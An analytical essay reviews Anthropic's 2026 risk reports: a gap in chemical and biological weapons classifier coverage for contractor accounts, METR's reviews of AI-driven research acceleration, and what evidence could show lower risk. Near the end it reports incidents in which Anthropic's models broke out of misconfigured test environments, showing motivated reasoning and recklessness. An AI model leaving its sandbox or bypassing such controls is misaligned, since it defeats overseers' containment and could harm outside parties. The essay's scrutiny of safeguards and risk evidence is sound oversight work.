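Anthropic rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons separately from the risk of new ones. It treats Mythos 5 as capable enough to need safeguards against helping with known weapons, so its rating for known weapons depends heavily on the classifiers that are supposed to block such help. The Next Web reports that Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025, but that about 133 million exchanges with contractors took place without them before April 2026.

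The Next Web reports that the February rating went from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, also counts this category among the two in which severity moved up, neither of them beyond "low". The post calls the change a "retroactive downgrade", which could suggest that the risk rating went down, but the term must refer to a worse verdict.

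The raised rating corrects an underestimate of a past risk. The gap in coverage added to that risk by an amount that depends on how many harmful attempts came through the contractors' route. The table is based on the assumption that the classifiers stop 95% of harmful requests wherever they run.

| Share of harmful attempts made through contractor accounts | Share of attempts that succeed with the gap | Share that succeed without it |
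|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 6% | 5% |
| 20% | 24% | 5% |

A small share seems more likely, because Anthropic itself did not notice the gap for eleven months, and outsiders were even less likely to learn that contractor accounts were unprotected. The company presumably also knows more about its contractors than about most members of the public. But a contractor who asked one dangerous question and received an answer would have found the gap without looking for it.

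Anthropic reviewed the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse. The strength of this finding depends on how it searched. If it had checked a random sample of 100,000 exchanges perfectly and found nothing, the true rate could still be 3 in 100,000, or nearly 4,000 harmful exchanges among the 133 million. Searching every exchange would rule out far more, provided the search could recognise a dangerous request split into innocent-looking questions. The phrase "clearly concerning" also leaves room for ambiguous cases. Outside these exchanges, Amodei wrote in his reply to Calvin that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons.

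The Next Web considers the gap more serious than the misalignment rating that most reporters led with. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's controls, because the company had relied on a safeguard without checking where it ran. It is less convincing as a claim about harm, given the review and how few people could have exploited the gap.

The corrected label for February is the same as the label for August, which may hide an improvement. If the gap closed in April and nothing else changed, the risk from this source fell between the two reports, perhaps only slightly. More capable models may have cancelled out the improvement, but whether they did cannot be determined from the ratings.

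In his review of the August report, Mowshowitz found Anthropic's disclosures alarming, but said he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to publish them all. His view of Anthropic improved moderately, on the assumption that it had not silently left out the worst ones. A developer that never looked for such problems could have kept its "very low" rating, so the labels are not a sound basis for ranking companies.

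### Automated research

Anthropic also rates the risk that AI systems take over or greatly accelerate research, especially AI research, with catastrophic results. In February, it rated this risk "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the evidence for this rating was mainly a survey of 16 staff members about what Opus 4.6 could do.

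In May METR agreed with the rating but found the evidence inadequate. It objected to the small sample and to Anthropic's framing of the questions. Its own research had found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if all 16 people had answered "no" and Anthropic had chosen them at random, up to 17% of its staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/16)), and even a unanimous staff could be wrong about the model.

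METR also raised a deeper objection. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research, but AI might greatly speed up research before it could do the whole job. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the report alone. It accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The absence of reports is rather weak evidence, since a company that automated its research might not announce it.

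So the February rating may well have been correct even though the published argument for it was poor. If Anthropic had repaired the argument and kept the same rating, readers would have had much better evidence that the risk was low, but they couldn't have seen this improvement by comparing the ratings.

According to the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's risk rating for automated research stayed at "low" in August, but with less conviction than before because models had reached the top of the company's best task-based tests. METR's review, however, gives the February conclusion as "very low". If "low" was the actual August label rather than a loose description, this rating rose too, and the blog's count of two raised ratings should be three.

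METR returned to the subject in November with much more information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible for the same reason that OpenAI could call GPT-6 Astra Critical and release it. A threshold for the pace of research measures AI's effect on that pace, while the risk also depends on what happens next and how the company responds.

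The threshold concerns whether automated research has doubled the pace of progress. Benzinga reports that Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's later estimate that scores on an index of benchmark results for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but with significant uncertainty.

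Those figures leave room for disagreement about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. If AI accounts for 60% of the extra progress and the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would bring the pace to 1 + 0.6 × 0.9, or about 1.5 times. If the overall pace is 2.8 times the old one, AI alone would bring it to about 2.1 times, just past a doubling. At an overall pace of 1.5 times, the threshold would not be met even if AI caused all the extra progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR, describing her colleagues' work, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Readers who require AI alone to have caused a doubling could conclude from the same central estimate that it had not. METR's estimates also describe October, while the August rating covers models up to 15 July.

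Mowshowitz was surprised that the result surprised so many people. He notes that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more about six weeks earlier. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which counts slightly in favour of its result because the researchers were not just confirming what they expected.

METR's May objection now looks well founded. Staff told METR's researchers that AI was speeding up the work mainly by assisting people, with fully autonomous contributions playing a smaller part. A rating based only on whether models could replace researchers would have left out most of this speedup. The evidence that risk has risen since February is stronger here than in the other two categories, because an outside group measured a change in one of the main causes of the risk. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the faster research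 increases the chance of a catastrophe.

### How far METR's agreement can reassure readers

METR has accepted the risk label in each of these 2026 reviews while criticising the case for it. An organisation that was just doing Anthropic a favour would be unlikely to keep calling its arguments inadequate, so METR's agreement deserves some weight. It deserves more where METR had its own evidence, such as its tests of Opus 4.6, than where it had only the company's report.

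METR had the best access for its November work, which is also the hardest to check. It wrote a report of about 100 pages after roughly 15 interviews and a study of internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points where informed people could disagree.

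ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply to this criticism, from co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that publishing the causes of the acceleration would harm Anthropic commercially and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promises a report on where the company stands relative to its policy.

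His argument is a fair reason to withhold technical details. It does not justify withholding what "low" means numerically, or whether Opus 4.6 would still be rated "very low" on the August evidence, because neither would help a competitor build anything.

### What a genuine reduction would have to show

If Anthropic returned its misalignment rating to "very low" in its next report, it would have to rate the same models under the same definition, or publish the bridging check, to show whether risk had fallen. It would also have to distinguish lower risk from greater certainty, for instance by stating that its best estimate had not changed but its range had narrowed.

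A fall in break-ins would be relevant evidence, but the company would need a large number of tests. Its first search found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. Suppose it later completes n similar runs and searches them equally thoroughly without finding any. If the rate had not changed, the chance that all three incidents fell in the earlier period would be

(141,006 ÷ (141,006 + n))³

This drops below 5% when n reaches about 242,000. Anthropic would need about 2.4 million clean runs to show by the same method that the rate had fallen at least tenfold. It could run that many automated tests, but the true requirement is larger because the incidents were not independent. Several runs of one exercise attacked the same company.

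Even if no further incidents occurred, the reason might not be that the models had improved. All four incidents happened in tests from a single outside partner, where a misconfiguration let Anthropic's models leave the test environments. Fixing the configuration would stop such break-ins and make the tests safer, but it would not change the models' motivated reasoning and recklessness, which could cause harm wherever a model has legitimate internet access. To show that the models themselves now behave differently, Anthropic would also have to replay the incidents with new scenarios that the models had not seen in training. Mythos 5.1's better results in such simulations are a start, though they varied greatly between scenarios.

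For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic would have to show that the classifiers run on every route to its models and publish how often they stop a determined tester. If regular audits showed that the classifiers' coverage of harmful attempts had risen from 80% to 100%, and that they still stopped 95% of the attempts they covered, the company could claim a nearly fivefold reduction in the share of attempts that get through, regardless of the rating it assigned.

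The automated research rating would be the hardest to lower. Anthropic would need evidence that progress had slowed, or that safeguards had improved fast enough to make up for its speed, and it would have to let an outside group publish enough of that evidence for others to check. Showing that its models still cannot replace a researcher would not be enough, because most of the acceleration so far has come from models that assist people.
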